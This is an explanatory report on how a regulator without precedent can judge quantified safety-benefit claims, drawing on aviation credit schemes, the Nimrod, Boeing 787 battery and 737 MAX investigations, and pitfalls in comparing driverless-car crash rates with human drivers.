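# Weak safety arguments in certification: how a regulator without precedent can test a quantified safety case

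## What a quantified safety case is and what credit it can earn

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that wants to build or operate the system usually writes the case, and a regulator or its assessor judges it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to three industrial disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

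Makers of driverless vehicles now face the same demand. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for such vehicles in June 2026. Under these rules, a manufacturer must show that its vehicle is at least as safe as a competent human driver. In March, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, had told the forum that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Where no fixed test can establish that a vehicle is safe enough, the regulator has to judge the quality of the manufacturer's argument.

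A safety case is quantified when its main claim is a number, such as a failure rate or a percentage reduction in crashes. Often the number expresses a safety-benefit claim, meaning a claim that people are safer with the system than without it. The applicant is the organisation that submits the case and usually holds the data. It may seek certification credit, which a regulator grants when it decides, based on the evidence, to count a requirement as met, relax it or waive it.

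Suppose a company has trained a neural network to spot other aircraft in a camera image and warn the pilot of a small helicopter, and that helicopters of this class collide with other aircraft twice per million flight hours. The company tells the regulator that its system halves that rate, and asks in return for permission to develop the software to a less demanding standard.

### Claim, argument and evidence

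*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. The claim is what the reader should believe by the end, and the evidence is the facts offered to support it. Toulmin used the term "warrant" for the reason why facts of this kind support a claim of that kind. In a safety case, the argument supplies the warrants.

Suppose the helicopter company's evidence is 10,000 simulated encounters, in which pilots with the warning collided half as often as pilots without it. The company claims that collisions will halve in service. To infer this from the evidence, the reader has to accept two warrants, that the simulated encounters resemble real ones and that pilots who know they are in a simulator react as they would on a real flight when tired. If either warrant is wrong, the simulation results can be correct and the claim still false. The 50 per cent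 figure is a precise measure of what happened in the simulation, but it doesn't measure how well the simulation matches real flight.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) holds that a justification is compelling only if the argument is indefeasible, which in ordinary philosophical usage means that no further information would overturn it. That is a demanding standard for any argument about how a machine will behave. In practice, a reviewer can ask whether anyone has looked hard for defeaters and whether the applicant has answered the ones found.

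### Equipment as an extra, and equipment that earns credit

A regulator can approve safety equipment without relying on it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a route of this sort for small aircraft and helicopters, which it set out in the FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016). The equipment supplements what the aircraft must already carry and may not replace any of it. Its operating limitations must include the sentence "No operational credit may be taken" for installing it. The safety evaluation assumes that the equipment will fail, however improbable the failure, and the applicant must show that the aircraft and crew can cope. (If a failure could have more than minor effects, the ordinary certification rules for system hazards apply.)

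Under that assumption the size of the claimed benefit hardly matters. If the collision warning prevents nothing, the pilot still has the helicopter that the regulator had already found acceptable. The exception is when a pilot comes to trust the warning and looks out of the window less. The FAA partly anticipates this and can require a cockpit placard stating that the device is not for primary use, but a placard is only a modest defence against habit.

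When a regulator grants credit for a safety claim, it relaxes a requirement in reliance on that claim. Aviation grades the rigour of development work by development assurance level, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to D for those whose failure would be minor. Under its non-binding memorandum *Net Safety Benefit* (2021), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will consider lowering the level by one step, for example from B to C, for equipment that brings an operational safety benefit. Engineers must still assign the same severity to each failure and meet the same failure probability, but developers do less work to show that they found their own mistakes.

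EASA's motive is the cost of certification. In its 2021 proposal to amend the helicopter rules, *Enhancement of the safety assessment processes for rotorcraft designs*, the agency argued that this cost often destroys the business case for equipment that would make small helicopters safer. A rule strict enough to keep a useful warning device out of the cockpit can lead to deaths, and any account of weak safety cases has to consider that risk.

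The memorandum allows this credit only for single-engine aeroplanes and small helicopters in the lower certification classes. The equipment must address a concern already identified by EASA or in its safety plan. It must not extend what the aircraft may do, for example from visual to instrument flight. This condition stops operators from offsetting the safety gain with riskier flying. The applicant submits a description of the change, a justification of the benefit, an analysis of what could fail and how badly, and the credit it wants. EASA can refuse, and it will not accept level D where a failure could be catastrophic.

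EASA calls its assessment of benefit and credit "qualitative and hence somewhat subjective", and therefore gives the decision to a board. The helicopter company may present a figure of 50 per cent, but the memorandum has no rule for converting collisions avoided into assurance forgone, or for granting a larger credit for a larger figure. EASA also warns against counting one benefit twice, because a drop from C to D might also allow a lighter method of showing compliance.

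The distinction between an extra and a credit is less clear than the FAA's prohibition suggests. The FAA's list of qualifying helicopter equipment bars operators from using these systems to satisfy an airworthiness requirement or gain operational credit, yet it allows most of them a lower assurance level. For example, a traffic collision avoidance system typically requires level C, but the list permits level D. An extra can therefore be developed less rigorously without weakening anything else on the aircraft. EASA's scheme also covers required equipment, and in that case the aircraft depends on equipment that the credit has allowed to be developed less rigorously.

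### The equivalence test for exemptions

Credit can also take the form of an exemption, where the applicant argues that a product is just as safe despite breaking an existing rule. For road vehicles in the European Union, Article 39 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) covers new technologies or concepts that are incompatible with the technical rules for vehicle approval. The manufacturer must explain the incompatibility, its safety and environmental implications, and the measures that ensure "at least an equivalent level of safety and environmental protection" to that of the requirements from which it seeks exemption. It must also present test descriptions and results "proving" that this condition is met. If these conditions are met, the national approval authority "shall" grant the approval, subject to authorisation by the European Commission.

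The system must be compared with the requirement from which the manufacturer seeks exemption. A claim that it is safer than the average driver does not directly make that comparison, because a rule on how a driver must keep control, for example, may provide more or less protection than average driving. The manufacturer has to work out what level of safety the rule provides before it can match it, and for many rules nobody has measured that. Article 39 also sets no statistical confidence level, minimum distance driven or list of outcomes to count, so the approval authority has to decide what "proving" means.

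While the Commission deliberates, the national authority may grant a provisional approval valid only in its own territory. It must send the file to the Commission and the other member states, and those states may accept the approval. The Commission can attach restrictions, such as a maximum number of vehicles. If it refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later. Vehicles built under the approval before then may still enter service in the member states that accepted it, so a mistaken provisional approval can leave cars on the road after it ends. This report discusses these provisions again with the Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised driving system.

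### What a regulator lacks without precedent

A regulator judging a familiar product can compare the applicant's number with an agreed standard, earlier approvals, known failure rates for similar parts and its own data. For a new kind of system, it may have none of these. EASA describes its main document on machine learning, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, as not yet definitive or detailed guidance. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe a then unfinished joint American and European standard. Its first release, due in mid-2026, was to cover only levels C and D because the working group had not agreed on anything for A and B.

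There are few past cases, but Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one at the FAA, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company and the regulator chose it for its low stakes and agreed on what evidence would be sufficient for this application. The network got no reduction in assurance requirements for being only one component of a larger system. A later applicant can learn something about method from this case, but not whether a safety benefit could justify a lower assurance level for a learned system.

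Failure rates are a harder problem because a newly trained network has no service record, whereas a hydraulic pump comes from a family of pumps with decades of service. Retraining also produces a different network. The applicant holds whatever data exist and decided what to log.

Learned behaviour also removes a fallback for reviewers who distrust a headline figure. Under DO-178C, the usual aviation software standard, developers must trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and their results, so a reviewer can check each step. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain why this tracing fails for a learned model. The model may contain millions of parameters, and different inputs activate different subsets of them, so nobody can isolate the effect of one parameter.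 The parameters come from example data, not from physics or a written requirement. Some models also build intermediate representations that engineers cannot interpret.

Engineers also lose code coverage as a useful measure of testing. In ordinary software, it measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, and a low figure means that parts remain untested. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. Durand and colleagues respond by treating the model as a closed box and estimating its probability of failure across the conditions in which it will operate. EASA's response, learning assurance, adds checks on the data and the training process. Both responses are reasonable, but the closed-box approach in particular makes the regulator rely more on the kind of number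 it has no precedent for judging.

Industry objects to holding learned systems to a stricter standard. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* call for the same safety requirements as for conventional systems with the same risk profile. This seems right about how safe a system must be, but it does not follow that the same evidence is enough, because the evidence that conventional software provides may be unavailable for learned systems.

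### False acceptance and false rejection

A regulator in this position can err by granting credit that the system does not deserve (false acceptance) or by refusing credit that it does deserve (false rejection).

Suppose the helicopter fleet flies five million hours a year and, at the old rate, has ten collisions. If the company is right, its system prevents five of them. If it is wrong, suppose pilots look out less and collisions rise to twelve. Let *p* be the probability that the company is right, and suppose for the moment that refusing the credit keeps the system out of the fleet. Granting the credit then reduces expected collisions if 5*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), which is true when *p* exceeds about 29 per cent. On these assumptions, fairly weak evidence is enough to justify granting it.

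But a company refused credit can still develop the system to the full standard, later and at greater expense. If refusal delays the system by one year and a mistaken acceptance goes unnoticed for ten, the comparison is between 5*p* and 20(1 − *p*), and the threshold rises to 80 per cent. Ten years is plausible, because chance alone moves an annual count of ten collisions by about three in either direction, which easily hides two extra. Over a decade the excess would be twenty on an expected hundred, about twice the chance variation, and only then would it begin to stand out.

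The numbers are invented, and other assumptions would move the threshold again. False rejection becomes much more serious if the delay is long or if full certification costs so much that the product is abandoned. It is also hard to detect, because the collisions the system would have prevented look like any others.

Wrongly accepting a safety case can affect other products if the regulator then bases general rules on it. When the Commission authorises an Article 39 exemption, it must immediately begin adapting the rules to the new technology. The FAA (2023) similarly rewrote parts of its helicopter standards to include special conditions and findings of equivalent safety that it had been issuing case by case. This is a sensible way to learn from experience, provided the early cases were sound.

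### The argument in six premises

Applicants rarely write out the whole argument that leads from a number to a credit. For the helicopter system, it is roughly as follows.

1. The comparison is fair. Helicopters with the warning and helicopters without it flew in similar airspace and weather, with similar pilots.
2. There is enough exposure for the number. At two collisions per million hours, a trial of 500,000 hours would produce only one collision on average even without the system, so a halving could not show up in collisions alone.
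3. Test results transfer to service. Pilots and aircraft outside the trial or the simulator will behave enough like those inside it.
4. No new hazard outweighs the benefit. False alarms, distraction and reduced lookout do not cause more harm than the warnings prevent.
5. The argument has no unanswered defeater. Nobody has raised a specific doubt, such as poor detection against low sun, that the company has left standing.
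6. Those who state and check the numbers are reliable. The company's engineers and the outside assessor are competent, candid and right about as often as they say they are.

The conclusion is that the evidence justifies credit of this size. The size matters because evidence too weak for a full step down in assurance level might still support a smaller or staged credit.

The conclusion needs all six premises to hold. A reviewer who is 90 per cent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 53 per cent sure of the set (0.9 to the sixth power). Without independence, the figure could be anywhere between 40 and 90 per cent. To guarantee 95 per cent confidence in the set, the doubts about the six premises must add up to no more than five percentage points, an average of less than one point each. If a premise fails, this argument has not earned the credit, even though the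 helicopter system might still be excellent. The applicant would then need either better evidence or a more modest request.

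## How weak arguments have passed review

An applicant can put forward a false premise in good faith. Engineers who have spent years on a system usually believe in it, and the helicopter company may think its simulated encounters resemble real ones. Deception requires someone on the applicant's side to know a fact that would change the reviewer's mind and to withhold or misstate it. Many weak cases fall between good faith and deception because nobody has tested the premise. For example, if the company never tried its camera against low sun, it has no bad result to withhold from the reviewer.

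An honest but optimistic applicant will probably explain what the simulator leaves out if the reviewer asks. An applicant who is hiding a test result may answer that question just as readily, so the reviewer needs another way to find the result, such as checking the raw test records or talking to the engineers who ran the tests. Neither applicant's argument deserves the credit it gets, and a reviewer who has only the document often cannot tell which kind of applicant wrote it.

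### How a weak case persuades

Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking evidence for a conclusion already held and overlooking evidence against it. People who write safety cases are especially prone to it because their task is to show that the system is safe. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown that producing a case free of it is "extremely difficult, or even impossible". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* points out that writing the case late adds to the pressure. Once the design is finished, any serious hazard the writers find means expensive rework, so they have a reason to explain it away.

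An applicant can also make a true result look larger than it is by how they present it. In absolute terms, the helicopter company's 50 per cent reduction is a fall from two collisions to one per million flight hours. If the less demanding development standard let through a software fault that caused one extra accident of another kind per million hours, it would cancel the benefit, but a reviewer could see this only by putting both effects in the same unit. If collisions had already been a hundred times rarer, the company could still claim a 50 per cent reduction, but the benefit available to offset new risks would be a hundred times smaller. The widely quoted crash reduction for Tesla's Autosteer, which the next section examines, was also a relative figure.

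Reviewers can mistake a precise figure for strong evidence. Suppose the company split its 10,000 simulated encounters evenly between runs with and without the warning, and counted 100 collisions with it and 200 without. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction in collisions would be about 36 to 61 per cent. A million encounters with the same proportions would narrow it to 49 to 51 per cent, but the simulator would be no more realistic. The early failure estimates for the Space Shuttle, covered in a later section, show how far a confidently stated figure can differ from experience.

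The applicant holds the data and usually chooses which tests to run and which results to submit. It may also supply some of the reviewers, since a regulator short of specialists can authorise the applicant's employees to check compliance on the regulator's behalf. These employees know the system better than an outsider could, but their employer loses money if they delay the programme. Everyone involved is under schedule pressure, which is greatest near the end, when the reviewers first have a complete case to read.

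Three official investigations make it possible to check these explanations against events.

### Nimrod: a case that its reviewers did not read

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all fourteen people aboard. Most likely, fuel had overflowed during the refuelling and touched a hot air duct. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes for the UK government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

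The aircraft already had a safety case. BAE Systems, its manufacturer, did the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, and the Ministry of Defence's project team completed the third in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. BAE handed over its work with 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlapped, since the fire hazard from the hot duct (H73) was in both. For many open hazards, BAE only vaguely recommended further work.

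QinetiQ endorsed the case without having read any of BAE's reports. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and asked no searching questions there. BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately withheld how many hazards remained. The project team did not read the reports carefully. It later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base, where engineers knew how the aircraft leaked and aged, had heard of the safety case.

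Haddon-Cave found both concealment and optimism. A careful reader would probably have seen through the concealment, since the open hazards appeared in BAE's work. People did not read carefully because they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after thirty years of flying. Thirty years of service is evidence of safety, but the aircraft had changed during that time. Engineers fitted the original duct in about 1969, added a cooling system to it in about 1979 and made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. The air force then flew the fleet harder from the late 1990s. A duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004, during work on the safety case, should have been a "wake up call".

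Money and time mattered too. *The Nimrod Review* describes the ministry's logistics organisation as under orders to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years, and a former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. Framing and false precision played no visible part. The Nimrod case was a retrospective study of an old aircraft, with no headline number and no request for credit. Its relevance to a new system lies in the review: a nominally independent company endorsed a document that it had not read. (What makes a check independent in substance is the subject of a later section.)

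### The 787 battery: a number from another application

The Boeing 787 case is closer to the situation of a regulator without precedent. Boeing told the FAA in 2004 that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries, and the FAA expected the 787 to be the first large airliner with permanently installed rechargeable ones. Existing battery rules did not cover them adequately. The agency warned in 2006 that these batteries were much more prone than older types to thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself uncontrollably, and in 2007 it issued nine special conditions.

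Boeing's safety assessment for the 787 put the rate of cell venting, a release of gas or smoke from an overheated cell, at about one in 10 million flight hours. On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, another vented on a flight in Japan. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, notes that the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours by then.

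If Boeing's estimate was right, the expected number of events, λ, was

λ = 52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052.

For rare events that occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of two or more is

1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ) ≈ 0.0000135,

or about 1 in 74,000. Each aircraft carries two batteries of this model, so if Boeing meant the rate for a single battery, the expected number doubles and the chance rises to about 1 in 19,000. Suppose a reviewer had been 99 per cent sure of Boeing's figure and had given the remaining 1 per cent to a rate a hundred times higher. At that higher rate, two events are roughly a 1-in-10 outcome. After the second event, the reviewer should be nearly 99 per cent sure that the higher rate is the right one.

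The calculation treats the events as independent, which they may not have been. Both aircraft operated from Tokyo in winter, and the NTSB was concerned that cold was a risk factor. If cold contributed to both events, their quick succession would be less surprising, but the estimate would have left out an ordinary operating condition. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three events in under 250,000 hours, about 120 times the estimated rate, and judged the original calculation "probably inappropriate".

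The estimate came from GS Yuasa, the battery's manufacturer, which had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use and knew of no failure among them. Each 787 battery has eight cells, so one venting in 10 million battery-hours is one in 80 million cell-hours. If 14,000 industrial cells ran continuously for two years without a failure, they would support a rate that low for industrial cells with about 95 per cent confidence. But industrial cells do not go through repeated changes of altitude, and the NTSB found no documented comparison of how the two kinds of cell would be used or in what environment. GS Yuasa's statistical method was normal practice in the industry. The weakness was the assumption that industrial use was similar enough to use on an aircraft, which a reviewer could have missed even after checking all the arithmetic.

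The estimate also matched Boeing's own requirement that the probability of smoke be below one in 10 million. When an estimate matches its target, a reviewer has good reason to ask how it would change under different assumptions, although the match doesn't prove that anyone acted improperly.

Boeing had to know how often a failure would happen and how bad it could become. Its assessment assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would not spread to the others, and that only overcharging could cause a fire. The main evidence was one test in November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail into a cell of a pre-production battery and the neighbouring cells did not vent. The battery was not electrically grounded as it would be on the aircraft, and it was tested at a typical flight temperature, well below the permitted maximum of 158°F. After the 2013 events, American and Japanese investigators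 ran five nail tests on whole batteries under various conditions, and thermal runaway spread to other cells in three of them.

Evidence against the assumption had appeared during development. A test battery burned at a supplier's building in 2006, and another vented during a test in 2009. Both times, investigators suspected an internal short circuit and the companies added protection against charging faults. The FAA knew of both events. At the NTSB's hearing, a Boeing representative pointed out that no runaway had spread in the nail test, the 2009 event or the abuse tests for qualification. But none of those abuse tests had driven a cell into runaway, so they could not have shown it spreading. Counting them as support for the assumption is an example of confirmation bias.

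The applicant's control of the data also mattered here. The companies told the NTSB that they had run other nail tests on whole batteries, but no records were available to review. Nobody has shown that those tests went badly. But if a test comes out clean two times in five, as in the investigators' small and varied set, a company that runs four tests has an 87 per cent chance of at least one clean result to submit. A reviewer who sees one clean result therefore needs to know how many tests were run.

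Several reviews missed these problems. Some of the reviewers were Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA, but others were the agency's own engineers, so delegation alone cannot explain the failure. The NTSB put more weight on how the parties documented the case. The assessment did not state the assumption that runaway would not spread. One special condition required a design that precluded uncontrolled rises in temperature, but no document traced that condition through the hazards and design requirements to a test. If one had, reviewers would probably have seen that nobody had planned to test the final battery by putting a cell into runaway. The failures the NTSB described could have come from honest optimism, without any intent to deceive.

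### The 737 MAX: a test result that the regulator did not see

In both fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a single faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's majority staff wrote the investigation report, so it is more political than the NTSB's, but the test record it cites is specific.

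The dispute over MCAS centers on how engineers classify a failure. They rank it by its expected effect on the aircraft, which depends on how they assume the pilots will respond. A nose-down push is a nuisance or a strain if the crew corrects it at once, but it can destroy the aircraft if they take too long. Under the guidance that Boeing used for the 787, a catastrophic failure must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and the assessment must show that no single fault can cause it. A design in which one sensor could set off MCAS was therefore defensible only if a false activation ranked below catastrophic, which required pilots to respond in time. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists Boeing's assumption about pilots unfamiliar with MCAS among the faulty ones.

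Boeing had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly to a false activation of MCAS. In 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to one and concluded that the condition could be "catastrophic", as Fortune (2020) reports from the committee's findings. That November, one employee wrote to another, "The reaction time was long." According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the committee found that Boeing concealed this result from the FAA and did not tell airline pilots that MCAS existed.

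A single slow reaction in a test was a serious defeater, even though it is weak evidence about the average pilot, because the classification did not depend on the average. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose the sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours and one crew in a hundred reacts too slowly. A catastrophe would then occur once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the permitted rate. A test pilot is also more skilled than most, and line pilots who had never heard of the system would have had less chance of recognising what it was doing.

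By the committee's account, an FAA reviewer could have read everything submitted without finding the test result. It is less clear whether people inside the company were concealing the result or were optimistic about it. One engineer may have found the test alarming while others saw an early problem that later training or design work would fix. An organisation can withhold a fact without any single person deciding to deceive, and the effect on the FAA was the same as if someone had.

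The committee also described pressure and compromised review. Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo and wanted to hold down costs and keep to its schedule. Plane and Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that Boeing employees carried out duties delegated by the FAA, and that the agency sometimes overruled its own technical experts. Disclosure is therefore not a complete remedy, because a regulator can still overrule experts who have the facts.

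### Are safety cases themselves to blame?

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and the best-known critic of safety cases, argued against relying on them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), with Nimrod as a prominent example. She objected that a document that presumes safety from the start encourages confirmation bias, and that companies write the case too late to influence the design and treat it as paperwork. Haddon-Cave had reached similar conclusions about military practice two years earlier. He proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", having the services write them with their own front-line staff, and making them short. He still calls them invaluable when people use them properly.

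Defenders of safety cases reply that prescriptive rules have the same weakness. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster, accepts that showing something to be safe is hard. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he argues that "exactly the same problem occurs with prescriptive rules", because such rules amount to a promise that whoever follows them will be safe. He considers confirmation bias a real danger and a strong regulator the answer to it, since the regulator's job in Britain and Australia is to challenge the case. He also objects that he found no source for Leveson's statement that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson helped to design the Australian regime and has a stake in its reputation, but his objection about the missing source doesn't depend on his impartiality.

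For the 787, Boeing and its suppliers followed an established procedure of listing failure modes, ranking hazards and calculating probabilities. Confirmation bias entered through the choices they had to make at each step about which failures were credible, which test settled a question and which service record was comparable. This counts against Leveson's (2014) claim, in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias because the applicant follows it and does not select what to tell the regulator.

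The 787 is an ambiguous example for Wilkinson too. The FAA had no detailed rule for lithium-ion batteries, so it stated what the design had to achieve and left Boeing to argue that it had done so. Under either regime, a regulator facing a new technology ends up judging an argument that the applicant has built. A detailed rule, such as a compulsory runaway test on the final battery as installed, would have removed much of Boeing's discretion, but someone would have had to think of the failure before writing it.

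Whether safety cases do better or worse than other methods overall is still unsettled. In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, and add that few safety methods of any kind have better evidence. They might be expected to defend the method, since they come from the University of York, where much of it originated. They reject some criticisms, such as the claim that companies only ever write the case at the end of development, but accept confirmation bias as a credible concern.

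As Wilkinson complained, Nimrod cannot show how often weak safety arguments pass review, and the two Boeing cases cannot show it for American certification. Investigators examined these cases because an aircraft had burned or crashed. Suppose a regulator has accepted 1,000 safety cases and three have ended in a public failure. If those three were the only weak ones, the rate of false acceptance is 0.3 per cent. If another 197 were just as weak, but their systems turned out to be sound or have faults that have not yet appeared, the rate is 20 per cent. The accident record would be the same either way. Looking only at failures also limits what the three cases can show about causes, because delegated review and tight schedules also occur in programmes that go well, and nobody has counted how often.

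To estimate how often weak arguments pass review, someone would have to draw accepted safety cases at random, including cases for systems with clean records, and have new reviewers check them for unsupported premises. This would be difficult partly because few safety cases are public and companies often cannot share their data, as Habli and colleagues note.

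## Safer than what? The comparison behind a benefit claim

When a company claims that its system cuts crashes by some percentage, it is comparing two rates. Each rate is a count of events divided by an amount of use, so the claim comes down to

reduction = 1 − (events with the system ÷ exposure with it) ÷ (comparator's events ÷ comparator's exposure).

The comparator is the drivers, machines or practice that the company says its system is safer than. The event might be any crash, a police-reported crash, or one that opened an airbag. Exposure is the amount of use in which those events occurred, usually measured in miles. A company can choose all three in good faith and still report a benefit that does not exist, because a mismatch in any of them changes the percentage just as a real improvement would.

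### Mismatched drivers, cars and crashes

New systems go into new cars, while the average driver's car may be ten years old. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) makes this point about Tesla and suggests that manually driven Teslas would be a fairer comparison. Insurance claims give a rough idea of how much the car's age matters. Di Lillo and colleagues compared 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis with human driving. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

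Waymo's record is the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes from the human groups. Drivers of the newest cars had about 14 per cent fewer property damage claims than drivers overall (0.12 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 0.86) and about 20 per cent fewer injury claims (0.08 ÷ 0.10). Both percentages are approximate because they come from rounded figures, and some of the gap probably reflects who buys new cars. A device that did nothing could appear to reduce claims by about this much if it were sold only in new cars and compared with drivers overall. This would make little difference to a claimed reduction of 90 per cent, but it could account for all of a claimed reduction of 20 per cent.

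The average crash rate combines very different drivers. Suppose that drunk or exhausted drivers cover 5 per cent of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else. A system that matched an alert driver would then have 31 per cent fewer crashes than the average. Whether this is a real benefit depends on whom the system replaces. A driverless taxi can prevent a crash by taking home someone who would have driven drunk, but a system that needs supervision may not if the same person is supervising it. Under the new United Nations rules, the comparison is with a competent driver, which is a harder test than the average. Streetsblog USA (2026) objected in a headline that human driving is far too low a standard.

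A human taxi driver in the same city is a closer comparison for a robotaxi. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares driverless cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the Uber drivers, while Cruise's crashed considerably more often. Evidence that one company's driverless cars are safe is therefore poor evidence that another company's are.

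Differences in reporting can distort the count of events. American drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and around half of all crashes go unreported. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required driverless operators to report much smaller incidents until it amended the rule in 2025. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by car insurers, gives the example of a car scraping its underside as it entered a parking lot. The institute's researchers reviewed 736 crash reports and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22 per cent of them. Counting all 736 would have inflated the driverless total more than fourfold, making the new system look worse. A company that counted only airbag crashes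 for its own cars but every police-reported crash for human drivers would bias the comparison in its own favour.

Even an event that looks objective can mean different things for driverless and human-driven cars. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined the types of crashes driverless cars have, and at first treated a tow as one sign of a serious crash. On that definition, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. But operators tow any driverless car that cannot resume driving by itself, whether or not it is badly damaged. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the data.

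### Confounding by road type

Motorways have few crashes per mile, so a system that drivers use mainly on motorways will have a low crash rate even if it does nothing to prevent crashes. In the following invented example, the system has no effect on safety.

| | Share of miles on motorways | Crashes per million miles, motorways | Crashes per million miles, other roads | Crashes per million miles, all roads |
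|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the system | 65% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.025 |
| Human group | 45% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.325 |

The last column is an average weighted by miles. For the system, it is 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 2.0 = 1.025. The company could truthfully report 23 per cent fewer crashes per mile (1 − 1.025 ÷ 1.325), although the system has prevented none. The system could crash 29 per cent more often per mile than human drivers on every kind of road and still match their average of 1.325.

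Statisticians call this confounding. Road type affects the crash rate and also differs between the groups, so its effect gets mixed up with the effect of the system. A reviewer can correct for this by stratifying, which means comparing the groups separately on each type of road. Here both groups have a crash rate of 0.5 on motorways and 2.0 elsewhere, so the benefit disappears. To get a single figure, the reviewer can apply the human rates to the system's mix of roads, which gives an overall human rate of 1.025, equal to the system's.

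Stratifying by road type removes only the confounding that comes from road type. Suppose the crash rate on the other roads is 1.6 per million miles in dry weather and 3.6 in wet weather, with or without the system. If the human group drives 20 per cent of its miles in the wet, its rate is 2.0, as before. If only 5 per cent of the miles driven with the system are in the wet, the system's rate is 1.7, and a false reduction of 15 per cent reappears within a single road type.

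The reviewer can also stratify by weather, time of day, driver age and vehicle age, but each added factor leaves fewer crashes in each group. Two road types, three kinds of weather, four driver age groups and three vehicle age groups make 72 combinations, so 100 crashes would average fewer than two per combination. The reviewer cannot stratify by something nobody recorded, such as a driver's feeling that the next stretch of road looks difficult. Drivers who act on that feeling switch the system off, and any crash that follows may be counted as a manual-driving crash. Random assignment would deal with unrecorded differences as well. A company that releases a feature in stages could randomly choose which cars get it first and compare all the driving in both groups.

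### A driver and a machine measured together

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) drives the car while a human watches and takes over when necessary. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* reports about 1.5 million miles per minor collision, against about 0.23 million for an average-driver benchmark. That is an apparent 85 per cent reduction in minor collisions per mile, but it reflects the software and its supervisor together and is little evidence of how safe either would be alone.

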